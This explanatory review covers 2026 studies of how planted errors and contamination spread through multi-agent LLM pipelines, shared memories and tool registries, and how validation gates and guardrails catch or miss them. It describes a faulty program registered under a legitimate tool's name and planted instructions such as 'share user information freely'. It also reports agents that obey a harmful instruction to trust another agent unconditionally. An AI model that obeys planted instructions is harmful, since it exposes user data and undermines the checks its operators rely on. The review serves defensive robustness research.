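|---|---|---|
| **Similar path** | Unaffected, 4.5% | Silent corruption, 15.3% |
| **Diverged path** | Detour with recovery, 40.3% | Combined disruption, 39.9% |

In one silent case, an image had a watermark. The router picked the same agents as in the clean run, and they called the same tools, but the final list of fractions was missing some entries. In a typical detour, symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells lengthened the run from three steps to nine, with repeated Python calls and fact checks, before the synthesizer gave the same answer as in the clean run.

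Keeping to the clean path did not indicate that a run's answer was sound. Of the runs that kept to it, 77% gave a different answer, compared with 50% of those that diverged. A likely reason is that agents often left the path because a tool had failed or the data looked wrong, which gave them a chance to repair the problem. Both percentages are uncertain because the cut-off for divergence is missing, and moving it would shift runs from one group to the other.

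The grid pools all three models, which differed in how often a run got back to its original answer. These detours with recovery made up 48.6% of the runs with GPT-5-mini, 38.3% with Qwen3-235B and 35.4% with Llama-3.1-70B.

### The cost of a detour

Runs that took a detour and recovered used a median of 1.5 times as many tokens as the clean run, and the middle half of them used between 1.08 and 2.49 times as many. Silently corrupted runs used no more tokens than the clean run at the median. When both the path and the answer changed, runs that stopped early used a median of 0.71 times as many tokens as the clean run, and runs that went on longer used a median of 2.1 times as many.

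Spending more did not reliably produce a correct answer. Of the runs that cost more than twice the baseline, 16.3% were correct, compared with 23.8% of those that cost less than 1.2 times the baseline.

These low percentages are hard to reconcile with so many recoveries unless "recovery" often meant returning to a wrong answer. Mazhar and colleagues define it as giving the same answer as the clean run, whether or not that answer was right. A quarter of the detours with recovery, or about 10% of all runs, cost at least 2.49 times the baseline. If these were all correct, and correct runs made up only 16.3% of the expensive ones, then at least 62% of all runs would have to be expensive and about 52% both expensive and wrong. But only 55% of runs changed their answer at all, and many of those were cheap because they followed the usual path or stopped early. The best explanation is that correctness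 in the cost analysis meant matching the benchmark's own solutions, and that many clean runs were already wrong.

### Differences between file types

Of the runs whose path changed, 80.6% were rerouted, meaning that the router picked different agents or an agent used different tools. The run lasted longer than the matching clean run in 37.4% of cases and stopped early in 25.3%. Some runs changed in more than one of these ways.

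Rerouting was common for all file types. Corrupted tables also tended to prolong the work, as agents retried the extraction or rechecked their results. But the work more often ended when audio was corrupted, because the audio agent stopped when it could not transcribe the recording, leaving the other agents nothing to work with.

Audio runs also diverged early and at similar points, but the timing for document runs varied widely. Removing a section often changed the path almost at once. A subtly wrong number could pass through extraction and validation and change the path only when an agent used it in a calculation. Mazhar and colleagues therefore suggest strengthening the parsing stage when runs diverge in the first tenth, and the checks on later calculations when they diverge after about a third. This advice can't help with silent corruption, which has no clear divergence point.

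The costliest corruptions were also hard to recover from. The figures are for GPT-5-mini.

| Corruption | Median tokens relative to clean run | Same answer as clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding errors | 2.4× | 23.3% |
| Watermark | 2.1× | 7.0% |
| Redacted text | 1.9× | 17.8% |
| Reduced contrast | 1.8× | 9.3% |
| Misread characters | 1.4× | 21.7% |

The low recovery rates don't necessarily mean the agents handled the corruption badly. If a redacted passage appears nowhere else in the workspace, the agents can't recover it from the files there. The agents could also search the web, so some successful runs may have relied on sources outside the files.

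### Why common guardrails would miss it

A guardrail is an automatic check that can raise an alarm or stop a run. Mazhar and colleagues say that the guardrails in current agent frameworks mainly check for failed tools, too many retries, low confidence and high cost. The run with pounds in place of kilograms would trigger few of these alarms, since no tool fails, no agent retries and the cost is normal. A strict cost limit could even prevent a right answer by stopping the run with stray symbols during its detour.

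The researchers inferred this from the traces and did not test any guardrails. Their argument is convincing for alarms that respond to failures and cost, but it offers less support for checks on the content itself. They recommend such checks where one agent takes over another's output, for example to verify that table headers line up with their columns and that values fall within a plausible range. A range check would catch an obviously impossible growth rate, but it would probably miss pounds mistaken for kilograms, because 12,000 and 26,000 kg are both believable loads for a depot.

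The system already had a fact checker to compare claims with the evidence in the files. The paper doesn't report how often the router called it or how many errors it caught. If the fact checker read the same corrupted extraction as the other agents, the wrong total would have matched its evidence.

### How far the results generalize

Mazhar and colleagues kept the router, the agents and the retry rules fixed, and they warn that the exact percentages are specific to this setup. Another system might correct more of the corruption or amplify it. They chose the 32 tasks for requiring several steps and different kinds of files, not as a representative sample of what agents do. They expect longer workflows to create more opportunities for errors both to build up and to be corrected.

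The researchers do expect their main finding, that a changed path and a changed answer can occur independently, to hold elsewhere. This seems safe, since the lorry example shows that it follows partly from how the distance works. Comparisons between particular corruptions are less certain, because 614 pairs across 21 corruptions and three models average only about ten per combination. The split between silent errors and detours also depends on which corruptions the researchers chose. With more changed units and fewer encoding errors, they would probably have found more silent wrong answers, even if the agents had behaved the same way.

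## A false entry passed down a chain of agents

In a chain, each agent works mainly from what the previous one handed over. Unlike the agents in the shared workspace, it often cannot return to the original file. The content also changes form, for example from a figure to a percentage to a sentence. Two experiments from 2026 planted errors at the start of a chain of four agents. In one, contamination was almost twice as common at the last agent as at the first, while in the other, more than a third of the planted errors disappeared before the end.

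### Four agents and a tool registry

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) studies unwanted content that stays in an agent system because the surrounding software keeps it there. One example of such software is a tool registry, which determines which program runs when an agent calls a tool by name. If someone registers a faulty program under the name of a legitimate tool, every agent that calls the tool gets the faulty result, but an ordinary log shows a successful call.

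In the cascade experiment, a Planner, an Executor, a Specialist and a Validator worked in turn. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, played all four roles, with separate instructions and working contexts for each. Wang planted content only at the Planner. This content was sometimes a false fact, but the study's scenarios also include preferences (always recommend Python), instructions (share user information freely) and personas (respond like a pirate). Wang calls the adoption of any of these contamination. The cascade used five scenario variants, each with 20 seeds under three regimes (no validation and two kinds of check between agents), for a total of 300 runs.

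A second model, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, labeled whether each output had adopted the planted content, because keyword searches had also flagged answers that corrected a false fact. Nobody has yet checked its labels against human ones.

The 100 runs per regime probably carry less information than 100 independent trials would. The temperature was 0, so a seed changed only the task's phrasing, the distracting content and the order of tool events. All 20 runs of a scenario may therefore turn out the same way. Without validation, the Planner's output was contaminated in 40 of 100 runs. The same total would result if the Planner always adopted the content in two scenarios and never in the other three. Wang gives no breakdown by scenario.

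### Contamination depth

Wang defines contamination depth in the text as the position of the first later agent whose output is contaminated, but in the results table as the average number of contaminated agents, with a maximum of four. In the 100 runs without validation, the Planner's output was contaminated 40 times, the Executor's 47, the Specialist's 72 and the Validator's 75. That is 234 contaminated outputs, or 2.34 per run, which matches the reported depth. The reported figure therefore uses the table's definition and does not show how far down the chain the content travelled.

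The final-output rate is the share of runs in which the Validator's output was contaminated, and the full-chain rate is the share in which all four agents' outputs were contaminated.

| | No validation | Shadow registry validation | Adaptive detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of contaminated agents | 2.34 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Runs with any contaminated agent | 78% | 60% | 60% |
| Final-output rate | 75% | 0% | 4% |
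| Full-chain rate | 39% | 0% | 0% |

Wang describes the rise from 40% to 75% as amplification by a factor of 1.9. In earlier conference slides, Wang had described the same experiment as having five agents, a rise from 25% to 75% and a factor of 3. The August 2026 text comes with the data for every run, so its figures are the ones to use.

### Contamination after a clean plan

When the runs in which all four agents were contaminated are separated from the rest, the results do not fit the pattern that the word "amplification" suggests, in which each agent makes the error worse for the next.

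| Agent | Contaminated outputs | In the 39 full-chain runs | In the other 61 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Executor | 47 | 39 | 8 |
| Specialist | 72 | 39 | 33 |
| Validator | 75 | 39 | 36 |

When the Planner's output was contaminated, the rest of the chain was contaminated too in 39 of 40 runs. This alone could only keep the contamination rate at about 40%. The rate rose because at least one later agent was contaminated in 38 of the 60 runs where the Planner's output was clean. At least 35 of these runs ended with a contaminated final output.

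The agents had separate contexts, and Wang names three routes by which the content could have reached the later ones: shared registry state, the results of tool calls, and messages. The registry and tool routes bypass the Planner's output, so the Planner can write a sound plan while a faulty tool stays in the registry, and the Specialist may be the first agent to call it. This would fit the largest jump in the data, from 47 to 72 runs between the Executor and the Specialist.

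Messages can also carry contamination that the judge misses. A Planner told to recommend Python may produce a plan that recommends no language. If the Planner passes the preference on as a requirement, the effect appears only when another agent has to choose a language. Wang found this kind of delay in a separate test of single agents. GPT-4o-mini ignored a planted instruction in all five trials when first probed, but followed it in all five after 20 turns of conversation.

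Wang does not report how many runs used each route. Another experiment tested single agents with parts of the software switched on and off, and contamination fell to 0% whenever names were not bound to the planted content. Wang notes that removing the binding also removed the means of planting the content, so the result is weak evidence that content moved between the four agents through the registry.

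The cascade also had no clean runs for comparison, as all 300 contained planted content. Some later agents might have recommended Python anyway, and the judge could have counted that as contamination.

### Validation at agent boundaries

With shadow registry validation, a new tool registration first enters a separate copy of the registry. A program runs three checks on it:

- It compares the tool's output with a stored reference output for the same input, and requires a cosine similarity (a measure of how close two texts are in meaning) above 0.9.
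- It looks for outputs of the wrong kind, such as a recommendation in reply to a factual question.
- It flags registrations from untrusted sources, such as outside plugins.

The system moves a registration to the real registry only if the registration passes validation. When Wang applied this validation at every boundary between agents in the cascade, the rate at which the false entry reached the final output fell from 75% to 0%.

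Validation kept the content out of the final output, but it did not stop all of it at the first boundary, and some got past the Planner. An average of 0.74 contaminated agents per run means 74 contaminated outputs in 100 runs. Only 60 runs had any contaminated agent, so the Planner can account for at most 60 of these outputs, and at least 14 came from the Executor or the Specialist.

A deployed system may not do as well, mainly because Wang generated the reference outputs before planting anything, which gave the validator a record of what a clean system produces. Wang calls the result an upper bound and says that validation gets worse if the references are generated after the contamination.

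A deployed system could have such references for some tools. For example, a developer can store a date converter's correct outputs for a few hundred inputs and test every new version against them. But a new task has no stored correct plan, since the Planner's job is to produce one. Even with a reference, the similarity threshold might miss small factual errors. Two delivery notices that differ only in the date would probably score above 0.9.

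Wang expects effectiveness to drop substantially without references but has not measured this. The adaptive detector, which looks for anomalies and adjusts its own thresholds, came close with a final-output rate of 4%, though Wang doesn't make clear how much it depends on information about clean behaviour.

One method in the study checks the answer without a reference, using a separate model call that doesn't include the contaminated context. Wang tested this on single agents but not in the cascade. It reduced contamination by 20% to 79% across eight models, with a median of 36.5%. For GPT-4o-mini, contamination fell from 50% to 25%, in 20 runs each. The method suits false facts better than preferences, because a model may know where the Eiffel Tower is but has no fact to check a preference for Python against.

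### From a planted figure to an approved conclusion

The second experiment is about changes of form. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents for financial analysis. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, a Writer turns these into a report, and a Reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, and the Reviewer has no access to the filings.

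In their example, the Researcher's output gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase. The Writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the report, which is internally consistent.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 such errors in 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about real filings. Right after the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three numbers per question, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In a first experiment, with GPT-4o-mini as the agents, they tested how many errors two detectors could find at each stage. One detector, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o, had to judge by plausibility alone. The other was a program that compared the numbers with the correct values.

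| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by number matching | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came before the Reviewer, as agents turned the figures into calculations and then prose. Singh and Pawar say that the 23.7% that both detectors missed at the end survived undetected. But agents may have left some of those figures out, in which case the detectors had nothing to flag.

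In their third experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, planted figures often did drop out. Without any checks, 96.8% of them were recognizable in the Researcher's output, 92.2% in the Analyst's, 65.9% in the Writer's and 60.7% in the final report. Wang's rates rose instead, probably because content travels differently in the two systems. In the financial chain, an agent doesn't see a figure that the previous agent omitted, whereas the registry in Wang's pipeline could expose later agents to the content again.

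These survival rates may also miss errors calculated from the planted ones. The evaluation checked for the planted number itself, with a tolerance of 2%. If the Writer dropped the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% increase calculated from it, the report would presumably have counted as free of the error.

### Multiplying the escape probabilities

In another version of the third experiment, Singh and Pawar put a gate after each of the first three agents. A gate is a program that compares the numbers in an agent's output with reference values and gives the next agent a note correcting any errors it finds. The gates caught 75.4% of the errors between Researcher and Analyst, 51.7% between Analyst and Writer, and 10.7% between Writer and Reviewer. The *escape probabilities*, or shares of errors missed, were therefore 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%.

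Suppose 1,000 false figures enter the chain. The first gate misses 246 of them. If the second misses 48.3% of those, 119 remain, and if the third misses 89.3% of these, 106 get through:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%.

The measured survival rate with gates was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to figures that the gates missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted them.

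They describe the chain as a first-order Markov process, in which the chance of the next step depends only on the present state. The states are the forms an error takes: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and approved conclusion. Multiplying the escape rates is valid only if 48.3% is the rate at the second gate among errors that escaped the first, and 89.3% is the rate at the third among those that escaped both. Errors in the same state must also be equally hard to catch. Otherwise, those that escape the first gate will tend to be the harder ones, and more of them will escape the next.

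The published figures do not meet these conditions. The percentages correspond to 261, 179 and 37 caught errors, a total of 477, although only 346 were planted. The gates must therefore have caught many of the same errors, and the percentages must be shares of all planted errors, including those an earlier gate had already caught. Together, the three gates caught 266 different errors, only five more than the first gate alone. Of the 85 errors that escaped the first gate, 80 (94%) also escaped the other two, whereas the multiplication implies 43%. No gate caught 23.1% of the errors, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. The survival rate of 16.2% can be lower than this because some uncaught errors dropped out on their own.

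Mismatched number formats are one likely reason the same errors kept escaping detection. Singh and Pawar mention figures logged as 71200 that appear in the text as $71.2B, and a program that can't match the two at the first gate won't match them at the second.

### How much the later gates could catch

Few planted figures were left for the third gate to catch, which weakens Singh and Pawar's reading of the 89.3% as evidence that an error is almost impossible to recover from once it is part of a narrative. The last column below shows each gate's catches divided by the share of planted figures still present, assuming that a gate flags only figures that are still present.

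| Gate after | Planted figures still present | Caught, of all planted | Caught, of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

On this reading, errors became harder to catch once they were in prose, but by much less than the escape probabilities suggest, and calculation made little difference.

Many errors also remained after being caught. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% of the planted figures were still in the Analyst's output, compared with 92.2% without gates. The Analyst may have ignored many of the notes, or quoted the wrong figure next to the correction. In about a third of the caught cases, the false value disappeared but the right one did not replace it, leaving a gap in the report.

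### Early and late checks

With a single check after the Reviewer, 58.4% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 60.7% with no check and 16.2% with the gates. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but their comparison doesn't isolate timing. The gates passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only report errors because no agent came after it. A fairer test would have sent the report back for revision with the same notes. That might still have been less effective than the gates, since the report would by then also contain claims derived from the wrong figure.

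The references available to a deployed system strengthen the case for checking early. The Researcher copies figures from a filing, so a gate could compare them with the filing before any agent calculates with them. The filing is a more realistic reference than a stored copy of an agent's clean output. But checking against it would be harder than in the experiment, where experts had already identified the relevant values and passages. A full filing contains so many numbers that a false figure may match one by chance, so the gate would also have to check the company, the year and the line item. To check the Analyst's percentages, it would have to repeat the calculation from figures it had already confirmed.

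## Wrong plans and intermediate results that later steps can or cannot repair

The Reviewer in the financial chain approved a wrong cost figure partly because it had no filing to check the figure against. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested how much such access matters. They define *re-derivability* as the extent to which a stage can use the original problem to rebuild what it needs. For example, an agent can recalculate the total of three prices only if it can see those prices.

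### Hiding and showing the original problem

Their pipeline solved arithmetic word problems from gsm_hard, a benchmark with unusually large numbers. Four stages extracted the figures, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. A program planted an error in the first stage's output by inserting a false intermediate step and an answer line with a wrong value.

In the strictest condition, each later stage saw only the output of the stage before it. In the other conditions, one, two or all three of the later stages also saw the original problem, starting with the stage right after the error. Bu and colleagues ran each condition with and without the error, on the same 120 problems at temperature 0. They used four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and switched off step-by-step reasoning mode in the models that had it. The table gives the share of correct answers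 when none or all of the later stages saw the problem.

| Model | Hidden, clean | Hidden, planted error | Visible, clean | Visible, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 80.8% | 57.5% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 82.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

In three of the models, access to the problem raised accuracy after a planted error from about 20% to almost 60%. Only part of that gain is repair. Qwen3-14B also improved by 30 points in the clean runs, because the pipeline loses information at each handover even without a planted error. In a single call without the pipeline, the same model solved 83.3% of the problems.

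A fairer measure is how many points lower a model scores with the error than in clean runs under the same visibility. For Phi-4, this gap fell from 64 points to 24 when the later stages could see the problem, and for Qwen3-8B it fell from 49 to 23. For Qwen3-14B it fell only from 36 to 27, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama solved so few problems in the clean runs that the error could barely lower its score, so its results provide almost no evidence about repair.

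Bu and colleagues also tested a three-stage pipeline, where access to the problem did not change Qwen3-14B's clean accuracy but raised its accuracy after a planted error by 43 points. This is much better evidence of repair. In the same pipeline, Qwen3-8B kept only 29% of its clean accuracy after a planted error, even when every later stage could see the problem.

Most of the benefit came from giving the problem to the first stage after the error. This alone raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 20.8% to 53.3% and added about 60 tokens per problem to the original 920 or so. Giving the problem to the other two stages as well added less than seven percentage points. This fits the case for early checks in the financial chain. In a separate test, the researchers planted the error in the last stage's output, where no later stage could correct it, and only 1.7% of the answers were right.

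To check whether the improvement came from the problem's content rather than from the longer prompt, Bu and colleagues gave every later stage the problem with some or all of its words replaced by blanks, which kept the prompts at about the same length. With all the words blanked, Qwen3-14B got 19.2% right, about the same as when the later stages never received the problem. Accuracy rose to 37.5% with half of the words visible and to 60% with all of them visible.

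They acknowledge that they fixed their statistical plan only after seeing the main accuracy figures, and they treat most of the other comparisons as exploratory. But when they repeated the main Qwen3-14B runs, the results differed on at most 4 of the 120 problems in any condition, so the large differences are unlikely to be noise.

### When the source is available but the error remains

Even when every later stage could see the problem, the planted error lowered three of the models' scores by 23 to 27 points. Qwen3-14B failed on 45 problems no matter how many stages could see them, but it solved 29 of those in a single call. Since it could do the arithmetic for those 29, the false message probably misled it.

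Grid-navigation tasks show more strongly that an agent can see the original problem and still fail to recover from a planted error. Qwen3-14B solved every task in clean runs, but after a planted error it solved only 2.5% with the problem hidden and 22.5% with it visible. Phi-4 solved 3.3% with the problem hidden and 5.8% with it visible. The title's claim that re-derivability *decides* what a pipeline recovers is therefore too strong. Access to the source makes a repair possible, but the agent also has to use it and trust it over the message it received.

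The prompts may have made repairs less likely. In every condition that gave a stage access to the problem, its system prompt still said it did not have the problem, while the user message included the problem for reference. Bu and colleagues disclose this contradiction.

More context does not help later stages if all of it follows from the same error. In another test, every stage received all the earlier outputs but not the original problem. After an error was planted in the first output, the models kept 21% to 28% of their clean accuracy, no better than when they saw only the previous output. Later stages had nothing from before the error to check it against.

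The researchers also added an inspector, an agent that reviews the work of the others. When the inspector could not see the problem, it changed no outcomes for the two Qwen models, and in clean runs it reduced the number of correct answers out of 120 by 23 for Phi-4 and by 16 for Llama. When it could see the problem, accuracy after a planted error reached 78% to 82% in the three stronger models. The inspector may not account for all of this accuracy, because the paper's label for the matching clean runs suggests that the other later stages could see the problem too.

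### A plan and a fact altered in an agent's memory

An agent can still have the original problem after losing other evidence. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed CORAL, a set of tools that lets a single agent record its plan and the facts it has verified. The agent can clear a cluttered conversation history and continue with only its instructions, the question and the recorded memory. It then has no more information about the earlier work than a second agent given the same memory would.

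In an appendix, they altered memory entries by hand in GAIA runs that had otherwise succeeded. When they changed the plan right after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the altered plan to the end. When they changed a verified fact several steps later, the agent often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in its conversation history. When they changed a fact recorded before a reset, the agent never recovered.

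This evidence is thin because Zhu and colleagues call the test qualitative and don't report the number of runs or any detection rates, so it may rest on only a handful of cases. They also don't say which model ran the agent in this test. The results show that all three outcomes can happen, but we can't tell how many runs "often" and "never" are based on.

Their explanation is convincing, though. The conversation history is a second source for whatever is in memory, and a reset deletes that history. They go too far when they call an error undetectable in principle after a reset, because the agent still has the question and a search tool, so it could look the fact up again. But nothing prompts it to recheck an entry marked as verified. They suggest storing each fact with a pointer to its evidence, so that the agent could check it after a reset.

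With the altered plan, the agent could still see the question, but a question usually allows many reasonable plans, so a plausible wrong one may not contradict anything in it. Writing a second plan would not expose the error the way recalculating a sum does, because a sum has only one correct value.

How often agents lose evidence by resetting their history depends on their training. An agent using Qwen3-8B averaged 4.3 resets per run when it had only been told how to use the tools, and 0.21 after training. The trained agent also solved about twice as many tasks. Runs that ended in a wrong answer had about twice as many resets as successful ones, but this doesn't show that resets cause errors, because a struggling agent also collects more clutter, which may lead it to reset more often.

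### Plan and memory faults in MAS-FIRE

MAS-FIRE, the fault injector by Jia and colleagues, covers both missing and false content. Five of its 15 fault types matter here:

- *Inexecutable plan*: a second LLM rewrites the plan so that steps depend on each other in a circle, come in an impossible order or require tools that don't exist.
- *Critical information loss*: the second LLM removes constraints or other necessary details from the plan.
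- *Memory loss*: a program deletes earlier messages from the conversation history.
- *Context length violation*: a program compresses the history so heavily that the agent has to work with gaps.
- *Hallucination*: the second LLM replaces correct facts with plausible false ones or invents reasoning steps.

The researchers tested three systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT wrote code, Table-Critic answered questions about tables, and CAMEL shopped in a simulated online store. Their robustness score is the share of tasks a system solved in a clean run that it still solved with the fault.

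They sort the ways in which systems coped with faults into four tiers, according to where the protection comes from:

- The *mechanism* tier is the structure of the system, such as automatic retries or a review loop. It repaired the immediate fault in every broken tool call that it responded to, although the task as a whole still failed in some of these runs.
- The *rule* tier consists of fixed program code, such as a filter for duplicate messages. In MetaGPT, it dealt with every overlong context and every flood of repeated messages.
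- The *prompt* tier relies on instructions that keep agents to their roles.
- The *reasoning* tier relies on the model to notice that something is wrong.

A well-formed false statement passes any filter that checks only format, so handling it falls mainly to the reasoning tier. Jia and colleagues report that this tier responded to 100% of hallucination faults. But the behaviours they list for this fault include fully accepting the misinformation and acting on it, so the figure apparently does not mean that the agents noticed every false statement.

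Jia and colleagues found that a shared message pool helps agents recover lost information. When critical information was missing, CAMEL kept about 67% of its successes and MetaGPT kept more than 90%. In CAMEL, two agents pass information back and forth. The researchers attribute MetaGPT's advantage to its shared pool, where agents can look up earlier messages.

This explanation is plausible, but they did not test MetaGPT without its pool, and Bu and colleagues point out that it remained untested. The two systems also worked on different tasks. CAMEL completed only 33% to 38% of its shopping tasks in the clean runs, with one attempt per task. Some of those successes were probably lucky and would not have recurred in a second clean run, which lowers the robustness score even if the fault does no harm. The finding also concerns details removed from a plan, although the paper discusses it under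 memory faults. Only MetaGPT has results for the deletion of earlier messages.

### Missing records and false records

The results within MetaGPT avoid some of these problems, because the tasks and the message pool stayed the same and only the fault changed.

| Fault in MetaGPT | Successes kept with GPT-5 | Successes kept with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary details missing from the plan | Over 90% | Over 90% |
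| Plan rewritten so that it cannot work | 55.9% | 43.8% |
| Correct facts replaced with false ones | 45.3% | 23.3% |

If the pool was what helped, it helped much less with false content than with missing content. The faults may not have been equally severe, since a false fact can concern the core of a task while a missing detail may be easy to guess. But there are also general reasons to expect a pool to help less with false content.

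A missing record often leaves a visible gap. An agent that needs the delivery date and finds none has a reason to search for it, and any surviving copy can supply it. If the record contains a false date instead, the agent has no reason to search, and if it comes across the correct date anyway, it has to decide which of the two to believe.

Redundancy therefore protects less against false records than against lost ones. A system with three copies of a date can lose two and still have the right one, but if two contain the same false date, a majority vote picks it. Write-back makes this likely because it produces copies that look like independent confirmation but all come from the same source.

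In a more direct comparison, Bu and colleagues let all later stages see the original problem and replaced the false message with text that contained no information, either a single line or filler as long as the message.

| Model | False message | One empty line | Filler of equal length | Correct message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 57.5% | 40.8% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 63.3% | 60.0% | 80.8% |
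| Phi-4 | 58.3% | 79.2% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 49.2% | 42.5% | 38.3% |

For Phi-4, a false message was clearly worse than none. It did as well with filler as with a correct message, so it could evidently work everything out from the problem alone, but the false message lowered its score by 24 points. Qwen3-14B did better with the false message than with the long filler, perhaps because the false message still included correct figures that the first stage had extracted. The two smaller models showed no clear difference between the false message and filler of equal length. Whether a false record is worse than a missing one therefore depends on the model and on what else the record contains.

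Instructions also affect whether later steps repair an error. In one MAS-FIRE test, Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to unconditionally trust the agent that generated the answers, then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. GPT-5 kept only 6.3% of its successes, while DeepSeek-V3 kept 70.6% because it often ignored the instruction and checked anyway. The stronger model did worse because it followed a harmful instruction more faithfully, much as agents accepted the outdated migration notice when it carried authority.

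### One wrong total in a plan

Suppose a planning agent prepares a training day with three workshops. The sign-up sheets list 48, 35 and 52 people, 135 in total, but an experimenter changes the total in the shared plan to 153. A catering agent orders lunch at €12 per person, and a transport agent books coaches with 50 seats.

In the first version, the sign-up sheets are still in the workspace. The catering agent opens them to find out who is vegetarian, counts 135 people and corrects the plan. Lunch then costs €1,620. The transport agent books three coaches if it reads the plan after the correction. If it read the plan earlier, it has already booked four, and the correction doesn't cancel the extra one. If neither agent has a reason to open the sheets, the wrong total stays in the plan even though anyone could have recalculated it.

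In the second version, the planning agent passes on only the total, and the sheets are no longer available. The catering agent orders 153 lunches for €1,836, and the transport agent books four coaches. A reviewer who checks the bill finds that 153 times €12 is €1,836 and that 153 people do not fit into three coaches. Every calculation is correct, and nothing in the workspace contradicts the total.

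A missing total would have been easier to handle in both versions.

| | Sign-up sheets available | Sign-up sheets unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| **Total missing** | An agent needs the number and adds up the sheets | An agent notices the gap and has to ask or guess |
| **Total false** | An agent can correct it, but only if it recounts | The agents have no evidence against it |

Some cases fall in between. If only the first two sheets survive, an agent can subtract 48 and 35 from the total of 153 and conclude that the third workshop has 70 participants. That number looks plausible until the agent reads in the plan that the third room seats 60. The agent then has good reason to doubt the total, but it still cannot work out that the correct total is 135.

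## False claims admitted to a logged shared memory

In many shared memories, a program or a model first decides whether to store a claim at all. The Correlated Promotion Benchmark (CPB), published in September 2026, covers this step. In its live half, CPB-Live, teams of agents work on a store that logs every write and retrieval, and a separate agent then answers a question using only the store.

### From a source document to a stored record

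The researchers planted the errors in the source documents they gave the agents, so a false claim first had to get into the store. In one scenario, two agents each receive a web text in round two about the new head of an invented county board. The new head is Petra Kyle in one text and Maro Dain in the other. In round four, another agent receives a register document that confirms Kyle.

Each run has six agents and six rounds. In every round, the agents read their documents and the records in the store, then propose one-sentence claims. They must cite the documents and any stored records each claim relies on. An admission rule then decides whether each claim enters the store. The rule can use the claim, the cited documents with their declared types, and the stored records, but not the researchers' key, which identifies the copies and the false claims.

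The *consumer* is a separate agent that reads the store as the run goes on. At its last read, it answers one question in at most ten words.

The researchers ran 100 configurations with each of four models, using the same model for the team and the consumer. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B are small open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5, released by Anthropic in July 2026, is far more capable. Sixty of the configurations cover agreement between agents, conflicts like the one over the county board, and mixed cases. In the other 40, one agent receives two documents in the same round. In 30 of these, the second document copies a false claim, either verbatim or in paraphrase. In the other 10, it independently confirms a true one.

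### Four measures on one small log

The log supports four measures.

- *Realised reach* is how far a false record actually got, counted here as the number of different agents that retrieved it.
- *Propagation damage* is the number of times the consumer read the store while a false record was retrievable.
- *Amplification* is the share of false records that a later claim names as its basis.
- *Adoption* is the share of configurations in which the consumer asserts the false value in its answer.

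In an invented example, a team plans a school trip to a museum that closes at 5 p.m.

| Round | Team | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 proposes "The museum closes at 6 p.m." from an old web page, and it becomes record 1 | Does not read |
| 2 | Agent 2 retrieves record 1 and proposes "Visitors can stay until 6 p.m.", naming record 1 as its basis, and this becomes record 2 | Reads the store |
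| 3 | Agent 3 retrieves both records and proposes nothing | Reads the store |
| 4 | No agent retrieves either record | Reads the store and gives the closing time as 6 p.m. |

Agent 2, Agent 3 and the consumer retrieved false content, so the realised reach is 3. The consumer read the store three times while a false record was available, so the damage is also 3. Amplification is 50%, because a later claim cites record 1 as its basis but none cites record 2. With a single configuration, adoption is 100%.

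Despite its name, propagation damage measures exposure, not harm. If the question had been about ticket prices, the consumer could have answered it correctly and the damage would still have been 3.

Damage is also insensitive to the number of false records. When the store accepted everything, the Qwen agents stored 10 false records across the ten configurations with a word-for-word copy, and the Llama agents stored 132. The damage was 40 in both cases, or four reads per configuration. This is consistent with a false record entering in round two and a consumer reading once in each of the four remaining rounds. The other 122 Llama records did not add to the damage because the consumer was already exposed. Damage is therefore closer to a measure of how long exposure lasts than of how far false records spread.

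Amplification has a different problem because it relies on agents to report which records they used. If Agent 2 had not named record 1, amplification in the example would be zero, even though the false closing time would have spread just as far. When the store accepted everything, Qwen's agents declared no dependency in any of their 78 claims in the 60 base configurations. The published share of false records that were later declared as a dependency ranges from 1% on Qwen to 82% on Llama, and it is unclear how much of that gap comes from differences in reporting. The researchers treat the figures as lower bounds.

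### Repeating a claim and mentioning it

To count false records, the researchers first used a provenance rule, which marked a claim as false if it matched the planted text, cited a false document or declared a false record as its basis. They later replaced this rule with a judge, Claude Opus 5, which labelled each sentence as asserting the false proposition, the true one or neither.

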